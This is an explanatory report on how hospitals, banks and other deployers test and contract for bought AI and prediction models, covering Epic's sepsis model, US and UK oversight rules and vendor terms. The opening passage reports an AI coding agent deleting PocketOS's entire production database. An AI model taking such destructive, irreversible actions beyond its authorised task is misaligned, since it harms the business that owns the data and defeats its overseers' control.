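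Railway made the most concrete changes after the PocketOS deletion. Volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, and Railway also delays deleting their backups. It has promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Guardrails, the product named in the title of Abdelwahab's post, did little to prevent such deletions, because its two policies at the time restricted only public web addresses and network connections. The 48-hour recovery period would not help if an agent logged in to a database and erased its contents without deleting the volume.

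Railway added the undo period within four days of PocketOS's loss and about two weeks after the deletion described on the support forum. Cooper said that Railway was already developing the improvements it was discussing with Crane, so the publicity may only have sped them up. Still, the earlier customer got an explanation of the rules, while Crane, whose post had 6.8 million views, got a direct message from the chief executive and a change to the product.

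Cursor and Anthropic came under less pressure. Days after the incident, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) had found no statement from either company about its part in the deletion. Both may have kept PocketOS as a customer, because Crane told ABC News that PocketOS would keep using AI every day.

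## How hospitals test the models they buy

PocketOS knew within minutes that its data was gone, but a medical prediction model can fail for years without anyone noticing. Its failures are usually low scores for patients who turn out to be very ill, and the hospital discovers them only if someone later compares the scores with what happened to the patients.

Researchers have several times tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff if the score is high enough. Epic is the developer and vendor, and the hospital is the deployer. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula.

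### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. Five measures describe how the model did:

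- Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Tossing a coin would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.
- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, which was 33%.
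- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, which was 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 12%.
- Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff have to deal with. The model produced alerts in 18% of stays.

For every 1,000 hospital stays, these results work out as follows:

- About 66 patients develop sepsis.
- The model raises an alert for 22 of them and misses 44.
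- It also raises an alert for 159 patients who do not have sepsis.
- Staff therefore have 181 patients to check in order to find 22.

Doctors were already treating most of the 22, so the alerts could have helped fewer patients than that. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both set off an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. That is about five per 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged. If checking an alert takes ten minutes, staff would spend over six hours for each patient the model might have helped. Sepsis is so deadly that a hospital could reasonably consider this worthwhile, but only if nurses keep responding to alerts that are wrong seven times out of eight.

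Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital is supposed to do before using the model. Tuning matters, but changing the alert threshold only trades missed cases against false alerts. It cannot raise the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

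Results varied widely between hospitals in later tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments. Its sensitivity was 14.7%, and the median lead time was zero minutes, so the typical alert gave staff no advance warning.

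### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model instead of the earlier formula, and it defines sepsis by clinical signs of infection and organ damage instead of by billing codes. Hospitals can also train it further on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had done this extra training. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

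| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

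The new version beat the old one on every measure at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86 at three sites) were close to what the outside researchers found. False alerts remain a problem, because staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

The last row of the table also makes the 60% less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. With those patients included, the model would catch about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded cases without the model, because these patients are already very ill when they arrive.

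### Why a model can work for its developer and fail locally

Differences between patients probably explain much of the variation, because sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where more patients developed sepsis after days of complicated treatment.

An alert is also less likely to be correct where the disease is rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. In a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, the model would produce 36 correct alerts and 94 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 28% of its alerts would be correct. In a hospital where 2% develop it, the model would produce 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11% would be correct.

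The model also depends on what staff have entered in the records and when. A slow laboratory or a nurse who types up readings at the end of a shift will delay a warning by hours. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for a prediction the doctor had already made. A correct alert helps only if it changes what staff do, which is less likely on a ward where nurses already screen everyone for sepsis.

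Local training should reduce some of these differences, but it makes the developer's results harder to rely on, because each hospital that trains the second version on its own patients' data gets a slightly different model that nobody else has tested.

### Local validation, from silent trial to withdrawal

Hospitals usually start with a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients but the staff treating them don't see the scores. After some months, the hospital compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. Testing a model that is already in use is less reliable. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and because those orders are part of the clinical definition of sepsis, the alert can make the patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates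 did not rise noticeably after the hospitals switched versions of the model. They could not run both versions silently for a proper comparison because the hospitals depended on the alerts.

The hospital then uses the trial data to choose a threshold. Copying one from elsewhere is risky. Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed well over 40% of cases at Michigan, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced many extra alerts at Emory. The choice also depends on how many false alarms staff will tolerate. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The team therefore chose a cautious threshold for its next model and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just short of its 80% target. Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts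 for the same patient, for example for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

Subgroup checks test whether a model works less well for some groups of patients than for others. The four-site study compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. This finding is reassuring but limited, because the AUROC and typical scores reported for each group do not directly show how many cases the alert would miss at the chosen threshold. The numbers were also small, with only 32 sepsis cases among Asian patients at Michigan. In addition, the study counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, this definition leaves out the overlooked cases and makes the model look fairer than it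 is.

After launch, the hospital has to repeat the test regularly, and whenever the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes its laboratory or its mix of patients. A record of how often staff overrule the software is also useful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a trial in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, that uses AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised the figure to 84%. Without the reviewers' records, nobody outside the programme could have known that clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The vendors earn part of their fee from savings on denied treatment, so they have little reason to look for such errors.

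Hospitals seem to find it hardest to withdraw a model. The University of Michigan used Epic's first version for live alerts until it moved to the second around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their criticism. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Some may have tested it and found that it worked for them, since results vary widely. But a hospital that has built its routines around an alert has to put something else in place before it can turn the alert off, and a bad model can easily stay in use for that reason alone. If hospitals set a minimum standard before launch, such as a sensitivity below which they would turn the alert off, they would at least have to make a decision.

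### How many hospitals test

The best national figures come from an American Hospital Association survey, which asks hospitals about predictive models that display results in their records software. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the survey in *Health Affairs* and found that 65% of hospitals used such models, and fewer than half of those had tested them for bias (reported in McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

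A newer federal brief is more encouraging. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, put use at 71% in 2024. Of the hospitals that used the models, 80% had some from their records vendor, 52% had some from another company and 50% had built some themselves. The brief also separates hospitals that test most of their models from those that test only a few:

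| Tested on the hospital's own data, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% |
| Performance after launch | 58% | 20% |

The share of hospitals testing all or most models for bias was up from 44% in 2023, which probably explains why Nong's team reported fewer than half. The figures are self-reported, typically by the chief information officer, and only 51% of hospitals responded. The survey did not cover the quality of the tests, so a three-month silent trial and a quick look at last year's data would both count.

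Hospitals with less money and support test less. In 2024, 76% of hospitals belonging to a multi-hospital system tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Some of that gap may come from large systems that test a model once and report the result for every hospital they own, which would miss the local differences that a test should find. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more, as did those that built their own models. But hospitals that bought a model from their records vendor have more reason to test it, because they know less about how it works.

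The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward and a belief that nobody requires testing. Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, which more money would not solve. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year and sepsis in 3% of them sees 30 cases. If the model catches 18 of the 30, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. A vendor could help by pooling results from similar small hospitals.

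Responsibility for evaluating models is also spread widely within hospitals. In the federal brief, 74% of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable, and a quarter named four. The brief likens this to the separate lines of defence that banks use. This overlap could equally mean that each group assumes another has done the test.

### AI note-writing tools

By 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI within their records software and another 24.7% planned to start within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. One common use is writing up visits. The software records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

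A visit has no single correct note, so a hospital cannot test note-writing software as it would a sepsis model. Instead, reviewers compare the notes with the conversations and count what the software invented or left out. Asgari and colleagues did this in 2025 for 450 notes that a language model had written under various settings. Clinicians judged 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.5%) to be invented, or about two for every five notes. They considered 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to affect care if nobody corrected them. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells note-writing software, and current models may well do better, so a hospital would need to repeat the count on the product it is buying.

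Doctors are supposed to catch the remaining errors before they sign the notes. Because people check less carefully as approving becomes routine, hospitals should test how well doctors catch errors as well as how well the software performs. For example, they could plant errors in practice notes and count how many the doctors find.

Patients have also objected to the recording itself. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI tool to record an appointment without consent. According to the complaint, the note included a statement that the patient had agreed to the recording. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. If the allegations are true, a more accurate language model would not have made the recording lawful. The hospital could have made sure that staff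 asked for consent, and the vendor could have designed the software not to record until they had.

### Guidance and disclosure rules

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance on responsible AI use. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, tell patients when it affects their care, protect patient data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after launch and train staff. It also encourages hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. Michigan's findings took well over a year to reach other hospitals through a medical journal, and a working reporting system could spread such findings much faster. But the guidance is voluntary, and it will not provide the money or skills that some hospitals lack for testing.

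Federal rules have moved the other way. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified records software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known limits are. They have also had to manage the tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) abolished both requirements in October 2026, in a rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but it still dropped all the AI disclosures. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that federal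 certification will no longer cover how vendors watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change.

ONC's main reason for the removal was that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients. That is plausible, but some public comments pointed out that the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee the tools needed the disclosures most. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of comments opposed the removal. ONC also argued that the burden of disclosure discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

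With disclosure from Epic, a hospital could have learned before buying the model that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and used antibiotic orders as an input. A hospital too small to run a meaningful test has little other information to judge a model by. Disclosure would not have replaced the Michigan test, however, because no document from Epic could have contained Michigan's results.

Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, but the discrimination rule still applies to hospitals that take federal money. A hospital can therefore be responsible for bias in a tool whose vendor no longer has to disclose what data it was trained on. The hospital can demand this information in its contract, and a large system probably has the bargaining power to get it. Vendors have already compiled the 31 items for their existing tools, so sharing them should take little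 work. Contracts will also need to cover updates, because after 28 December no certification rule will require vendors to revise the information when a model changes.

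## How banks validate models they did not build

Supervisors inspect banks, so banks have less freedom than US hospitals, which mostly decide for themselves how to test a model they buy. In 2011 US supervisors issued guidance on how banks should test their models, including the ones they buy. In April 2026 they loosened that guidance and excluded generative AI from it.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly wrote the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's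 chance of default, and also a method that relies on expert opinion, provided the result is a number.

A model can do damage because it is wrong or because someone misuses it, for instance by applying a mortgage model to car loans. The main safeguard in the guidance is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who have the competence to find a model's faults, an incentive to look for them, and the influence to get them fixed. An analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch has an incentive to overlook faults, and an analyst whom the head of lending can ignore can't get them fixed.

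Under this guidance, banks were to validate a model by examining its design and the evidence for that design, monitoring whether it still worked as intended, and comparing its estimates with what later happened. They were also to review every model at least once a year, validate material changes before using them, and keep a firm-wide inventory with each model's purpose, restrictions, last update and validation dates. The board was ultimately responsible, though it could delegate the work to senior managers.

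A bank that bought a model still had to validate its own use of it, following the same principles that applied to models the bank had built.

### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the OCC's copy of SR 11-7 and its examiners' handbook on model risk. The table compares the new text with the 2011 one, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

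| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and most rule-based software are out |
| Which banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Vendor models | Validate them, and plan for losing the vendor | Validate them; nothing on losing the vendor |
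| The board | Ultimately responsible | No mention |
| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Excluded |
| Status | Describes what supervisors expect | Not enforceable; no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The change in status is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already adopted a rule in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

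The agencies excluded generative AI, such as a language model that writes to customers, from the guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a credit-scoring model that predicts defaults. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion narrowly and thinks banks are still under a general expectation to manage the risks of generative tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the details themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

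A tool that drafts letters was arguably outside the 2011 definition of a model too, because a letter is not a quantitative estimate. But the 2011 guidance called for a "rigorous control process" for methods outside that definition. Coverage has shrunk most clearly for language models that produce numbers. One that scores complaints by urgency, for example, would probably have counted as a model in 2011 but does not now.

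Smaller banks probably depend most on vendors because few can afford to build their own models, but the new guidance is mostly not aimed at them.

### Testing a model the bank cannot open

Suppose a bank licenses a credit model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The vendor keeps the code secret. The 2011 guidance, which is more detailed on this than its successor, leads to roughly these steps:

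1. **Ask for documents.** The bank requests the vendor's evidence on design, training data, test results and known limitations, and checks whether the borrowers in the data resemble its own. It often gets less than it wants. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models*, by a consultancy that does this work for banks, lists thin documentation, missing development data and no chance to interview the developer among the usual obstacles.
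2. **Test the model on the bank's own outcomes.** The bank runs 5,000 old loans through the model, which predicts that 3%, or 150, will default. In fact 205 did. If defaults were independent, chance would usually keep the number between about 126 and 174. A recession makes many borrowers default together, so the bank has to work out whether the economy or the model explains the gap.
3. **Vary the inputs.** If raising an applicant's income by $100 changes the estimate from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable, and the bank can discover this without seeing the code.
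4. **Compare it with a benchmark.** This could be a simple in-house formula or a credit bureau's score. A disagreement does not prove the vendor's model wrong, but it shows the bank which applications to investigate. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both models may have learned from similar data.
5. **Limit its use.** The bank might allow the model only for loans under $25,000, where the tests went well, and send the rest to staff.
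6. **Track overrides.** If loan officers often reject the model's estimate and turn out to be right, the model needs work.
7. **Plan an exit.** The bank keeps its old scoring method in working order, or lines up another vendor, in case the vendor fails or the contract ends.

The outcome test covers only the applicants the bank accepted, because the bank does not learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can therefore pass, and those borrowers bear most of the harm.

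### Why language models are harder to validate

These steps work best when a model produces a number, has one purpose and stays the same until the bank replaces it. A general-purpose language model used to write letters meets none of these conditions.

Like the notes that AI drafts for doctors, a letter has no single correct version, so someone has to read and judge it. The model may also give different answers to the same complaint, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

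A developer's documents describe how the model performs on general tests, such as coding problems or exam questions, so they cannot show whether it applies one bank's refund rules correctly. The bank decides what to use the model for, so it has to validate each use separately. A bank that uses one licensed model to draft letters, summarise calls and search its policies needs three entries in its model inventory. Staff can also add uses without telling anyone, for example by asking the drafting tool whether to uphold a complaint.

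Changes by the vendor cause the most trouble. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that adjusts a model should test the old and new versions side by side and, if the new one is no better, expect to do more work before switching. The guidance assumes the bank decides when to switch, but the vendor usually makes that decision for a licensed model.

### Retesting a complaint drafter after a version change

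Suppose a bank uses a licensed language model to draft replies to complaints, which employees check and send. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new version. The bank has a set of 400 old complaints with known right answers, including 40 from customers who want a refund after fraud. It runs them all through both versions with the same instructions. Reviewers who do not know which version wrote which draft then mark the serious errors, such as a wrong decision, a wrong sum, an invented fact or a missing notice of the right to appeal.

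| Drafts with a serious error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud refunds (40 complaints) | 1 | 7 |
| Everything else (360 complaints) | 15 | 5 |
| Total (400 complaints) | 16 (4%) | 12 (3%) |

Suppose the new version corrected 11 of the old version's errors and introduced 7 new ones, for a net reduction of four. If neither version were better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the bank has little evidence of any overall improvement.

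The fraud complaints look much worse, with six new errors and no corrections. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided only about 3% of the time. But a bank that looks at ten types of complaint will sometimes find one such result by luck, so it should test more fraud complaints before drawing a conclusion. It should also run the old version twice to see how many errors appear or disappear when nothing has changed.

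If the larger test confirms that the share of bad drafts rose from 2.5% to 17.5%, and the bank receives 5,000 fraud complaints a year, the new version will produce about 750 more bad drafts a year. If employees catch 80% of them, about 150 more customers a year will get a wrong letter. Reviewing the first 800 drafts, at six minutes each, takes 80 hours and costs $3,200 at $40 an hour.

The bank can rewrite its instructions to the model and test again, or keep the old version for fraud complaints until the vendor retires it. It can also have employees answer those complaints without a draft from the model, which needs no help from the vendor.

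The bank can do none of this if it does not know about the change. An easy precaution is to run the same 50 complaints through the model every week and compare the drafts. That would reveal a sudden change in style or a collapse in quality, but not a doubling of the error rate from 4% to 8%, which would mean only four errors in 50 drafts instead of two.

### What UK financial firms report

The best figures on how financial firms handle bought-in AI come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey the firms they regulate every two years. They published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked detailed questions about agents. The table compares the results with those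 in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Its 2026 figures on important systems come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| AI uses that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |
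| Third-party share of those highly material uses | 35% | 53% |

Firms rate a use as highly material if it matters a great deal to their finances, decisions or customers. Vendors now supply the AI for more than half of these uses, up from about a third.

The regulators warned against direct comparisons because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of all systems, so a few big firms joining or leaving could change the percentages considerably. Still, the third-party share of all uses was 17% in 2022 and has risen in both surveys since, so the increase is probably real.

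Firms admit that they know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build, and they have little reason to tell a regulator this unless it is true. In 2026, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Vendors' assurances and contracts were relied on by 81%, and 54% reported difficulty applying model risk principles to vendor models. In 2024, 46% of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used and 34% had a "complete understanding". That question covered bought and in-house AI together, so the results do not show whether understanding of vendor models has improved or worsened.

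### When many banks depend on the same suppliers

Concentration risk is the danger that one supplier's failure hits many firms at once. Suppose 20 banks each use a different model, and each model independently fails on one day in 100. On almost every day, at least 18 of the banks are working normally. If all 20 use the same model, they still fail on one day in 100, but all on the same day, so customers have no other bank to turn to. Likewise, a version of the model that mishandles fraud refunds would do so at every bank.

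No bank can discover this by validating its own model. An exit plan may not help much either, because the alternative vendor may have built its product on the same developer's model, or may not have the computing capacity to serve hundreds of banks that switch to it at once.

In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. The 2024 survey also covered models, and the top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that frontier AI was connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers.

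British regulators have some power over the suppliers themselves. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, and it has designated four: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's UK company. Oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026. The regulators can require these companies to test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess their resilience every year, and report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers.

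Wraight points out that oversight under these powers concerns resilience and that designation is not authorisation. A model that stays online while giving customers wrong answers would probably not breach the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although the regulators can oversee the cloud companies that host their models. The banks remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans.

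In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of waiting to see what happens with AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), maintaining that the Bank is acting proactively. The Bank and the FCA have also set up a group with industry, the AI Consortium, which is studying concentration among model providers, but this work does not make it possible to inspect a provider.

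### Better control or more paperwork?

Some of the survey results suggest that supervision leads firms to produce a lot of documentation. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. The reliance on vendors' assurances also suggests this, because a bank can satisfy an examiner with a file of certificates without anyone at the bank having tested the product.

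Other results suggest restraint. Although 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed agents, only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one sensitive task such as executing trades or initiating payments. In EY's December survey of businesses and governments generally, 21% already let agents initiate financial transactions. The surveys differ in their questions and countries, and banks might be careful with payments even without supervision, but the gap is consistent with supervision making firms cautious.

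The 2011 guidance contains a good test of whether validation is more than paperwork, namely whether the bank has changed or restricted models because of its validators' findings. A supervisor could ask for the last ten such cases. If a bank has 300 validation reports but no such cases, its validation is probably only paperwork. Neither the US agencies nor the British survey has published figures on these cases, so nobody outside the banks can say how often validation leads to changes or restrictions.

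Supervision probably matters most where a bank's own money is not at stake. A bank has good reason to test its credit model whatever the guidance requires, because it loses money on its loans if it underestimates defaults. It has less reason to check whether a drafting tool wrongly refuses fraud refunds, because those refusals save it money unless the customers appeal. The US guidance still covers the credit model but not the drafting tool.

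## Who pays under vendor contracts and insurance

Most financial firms in the 2026 British survey relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, but standard contracts give them little protection. The leading developers agree to defend business customers against copyright suits, but they don't guarantee that a model's answers will be right, and they cap most other claims at a year's fees. Some insurers are excluding AI-related losses from policies that a deployer might expect to cover what the contracts don't.

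### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The table compares the terms a business accepts if it buys directly from either developer without negotiating. The Anthropic column follows Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of 23 November 2026. Those terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

OpenAI's main agreement is dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes or summarises the agreement's liability cap, excluded losses and rules on ending the contract. The other entries come from the May 2025 version of the agreement and from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

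| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None on performance; "as is" |
| Responsibility for outputs | The customer's, including checking accuracy | The customer's, who must also warn its users to check facts |
| Liability cap | Payments in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's bills | Indemnities |
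| Excluded losses | Indirect losses and lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Indirect losses; lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data; the cost of a substitute |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims over the service or its output | Intellectual property claims over paid use or output |
| Main conditions | No beta features; filters left on; output not altered or combined with other products | Output not altered or combined with other technology; no claims caused by the customer's own data |
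| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims over its inputs or over forbidden uses |
| Usage policy | OpenAI may suspend customers who break it | Anthropic may suspend customers who break it; high-risk uses carry extra requirements |
| Data | No training without consent; deletion within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | No training; deletion on request, with exceptions |
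| Notice of changes | Only if an update materially reduces what the service does | None for models in the main terms; 30 days for most changes to the terms |
| Audit | A copy of an independent security audit once a year | No right in the main terms; Anthropic offers security audit reports |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic takes responsibility for a wrong answer. OpenAI's warranty goes slightly further than Anthropic's, but a model that invents a refund rule may not breach it, because the documentation warns of errors. The warning that Anthropic requires its customers to give their users probably protects Anthropic more than the deployer, since Air Canada lost its case even though it pointed to the correct rule elsewhere on its website.

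The cap limits what a customer can recover but not the indemnity the customer gives, so a deployer may have to pay for claims against the developer. If a traveller sued both a travel company and OpenAI over a chatbot's mistake, the May 2025 agreement would require the travel company to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the chatbot is the travel company's application.

Anthropic's version is narrower. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to forbidden uses, except to the extent that Anthropic itself broke the law or the contract. But "related to" could cover many claims, since every answer starts from an input.

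The terms on model changes don't suit a deployer that validates its systems. If an update materially reduces what OpenAI's service does, the customer has five business days from the notice to decide whether to leave. A bank that wanted to retest its system on 400 old complaints before deciding would have to finish in that time. If a new version made fewer errors overall but more on fraud refunds, OpenAI might not count it as a reduction. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access for several reasons, including a material increase in the cost of providing the service, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses.

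Both companies send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so the public may never learn whether arbitrators enforce these clauses. The clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and many countries do not let a company limit its liability for fraud.

### Google, Microsoft and the new terms for agents

Google's terms of 12 October 2026 divide the risk in much the same way. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, Google disclaims all warranties as far as the law permits, covers customers against intellectual property claims, and requires them to defend Google against claims over their data and applications. Google is more generous about discontinuation, giving 12 months' notice before it ends a service or an important function, but this does not help a deployer whose model changes while the service continues.

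Google's indemnity for generated output applies only to paid use of services on a published list. An April 2026 version of that list (Google Cloud, 2026) includes models such as Gemini only in their generally available versions, so the indemnity doesn't cover a deployer that uses a preview version.

Microsoft was among the companies that offered business customers copyright protection by the end of 2023, but its consumer terms differ. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of six AI services, including Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, as of November 2025. None assured users of accuracy, and all six companies reserved the right to change the service without notice. These terms apply to an employee who uses a personal account for work, regardless of what the employer has negotiated for its own licence.

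Developers have also begun to write terms for agents. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make the customer responsible for what its agents do, including any purchases, and for overseeing them at a level appropriate to the possible consequences. In October, Google extended the indemnity it receives from customers to cover breaches that involve AI agents. Both changes put the risk of an agent's mistakes on the customer, who sets its permissions. This is sensible when the customer gave the agent a password with too much access, but less so when the model fails to follow a clear instruction.

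### When an integrator stands in between

A deployer that buys from an integrator often has no contract with the developer. Anthropic's copyright indemnity protects "Customer", which in an arrangement like Engine's would be whichever company buys the model. The deployer gets only the protection the integrator chooses to pass on, which may be none. For example, the AI terms of IPsoft, a business software company, exclude infringement by output from the claims the company covers.

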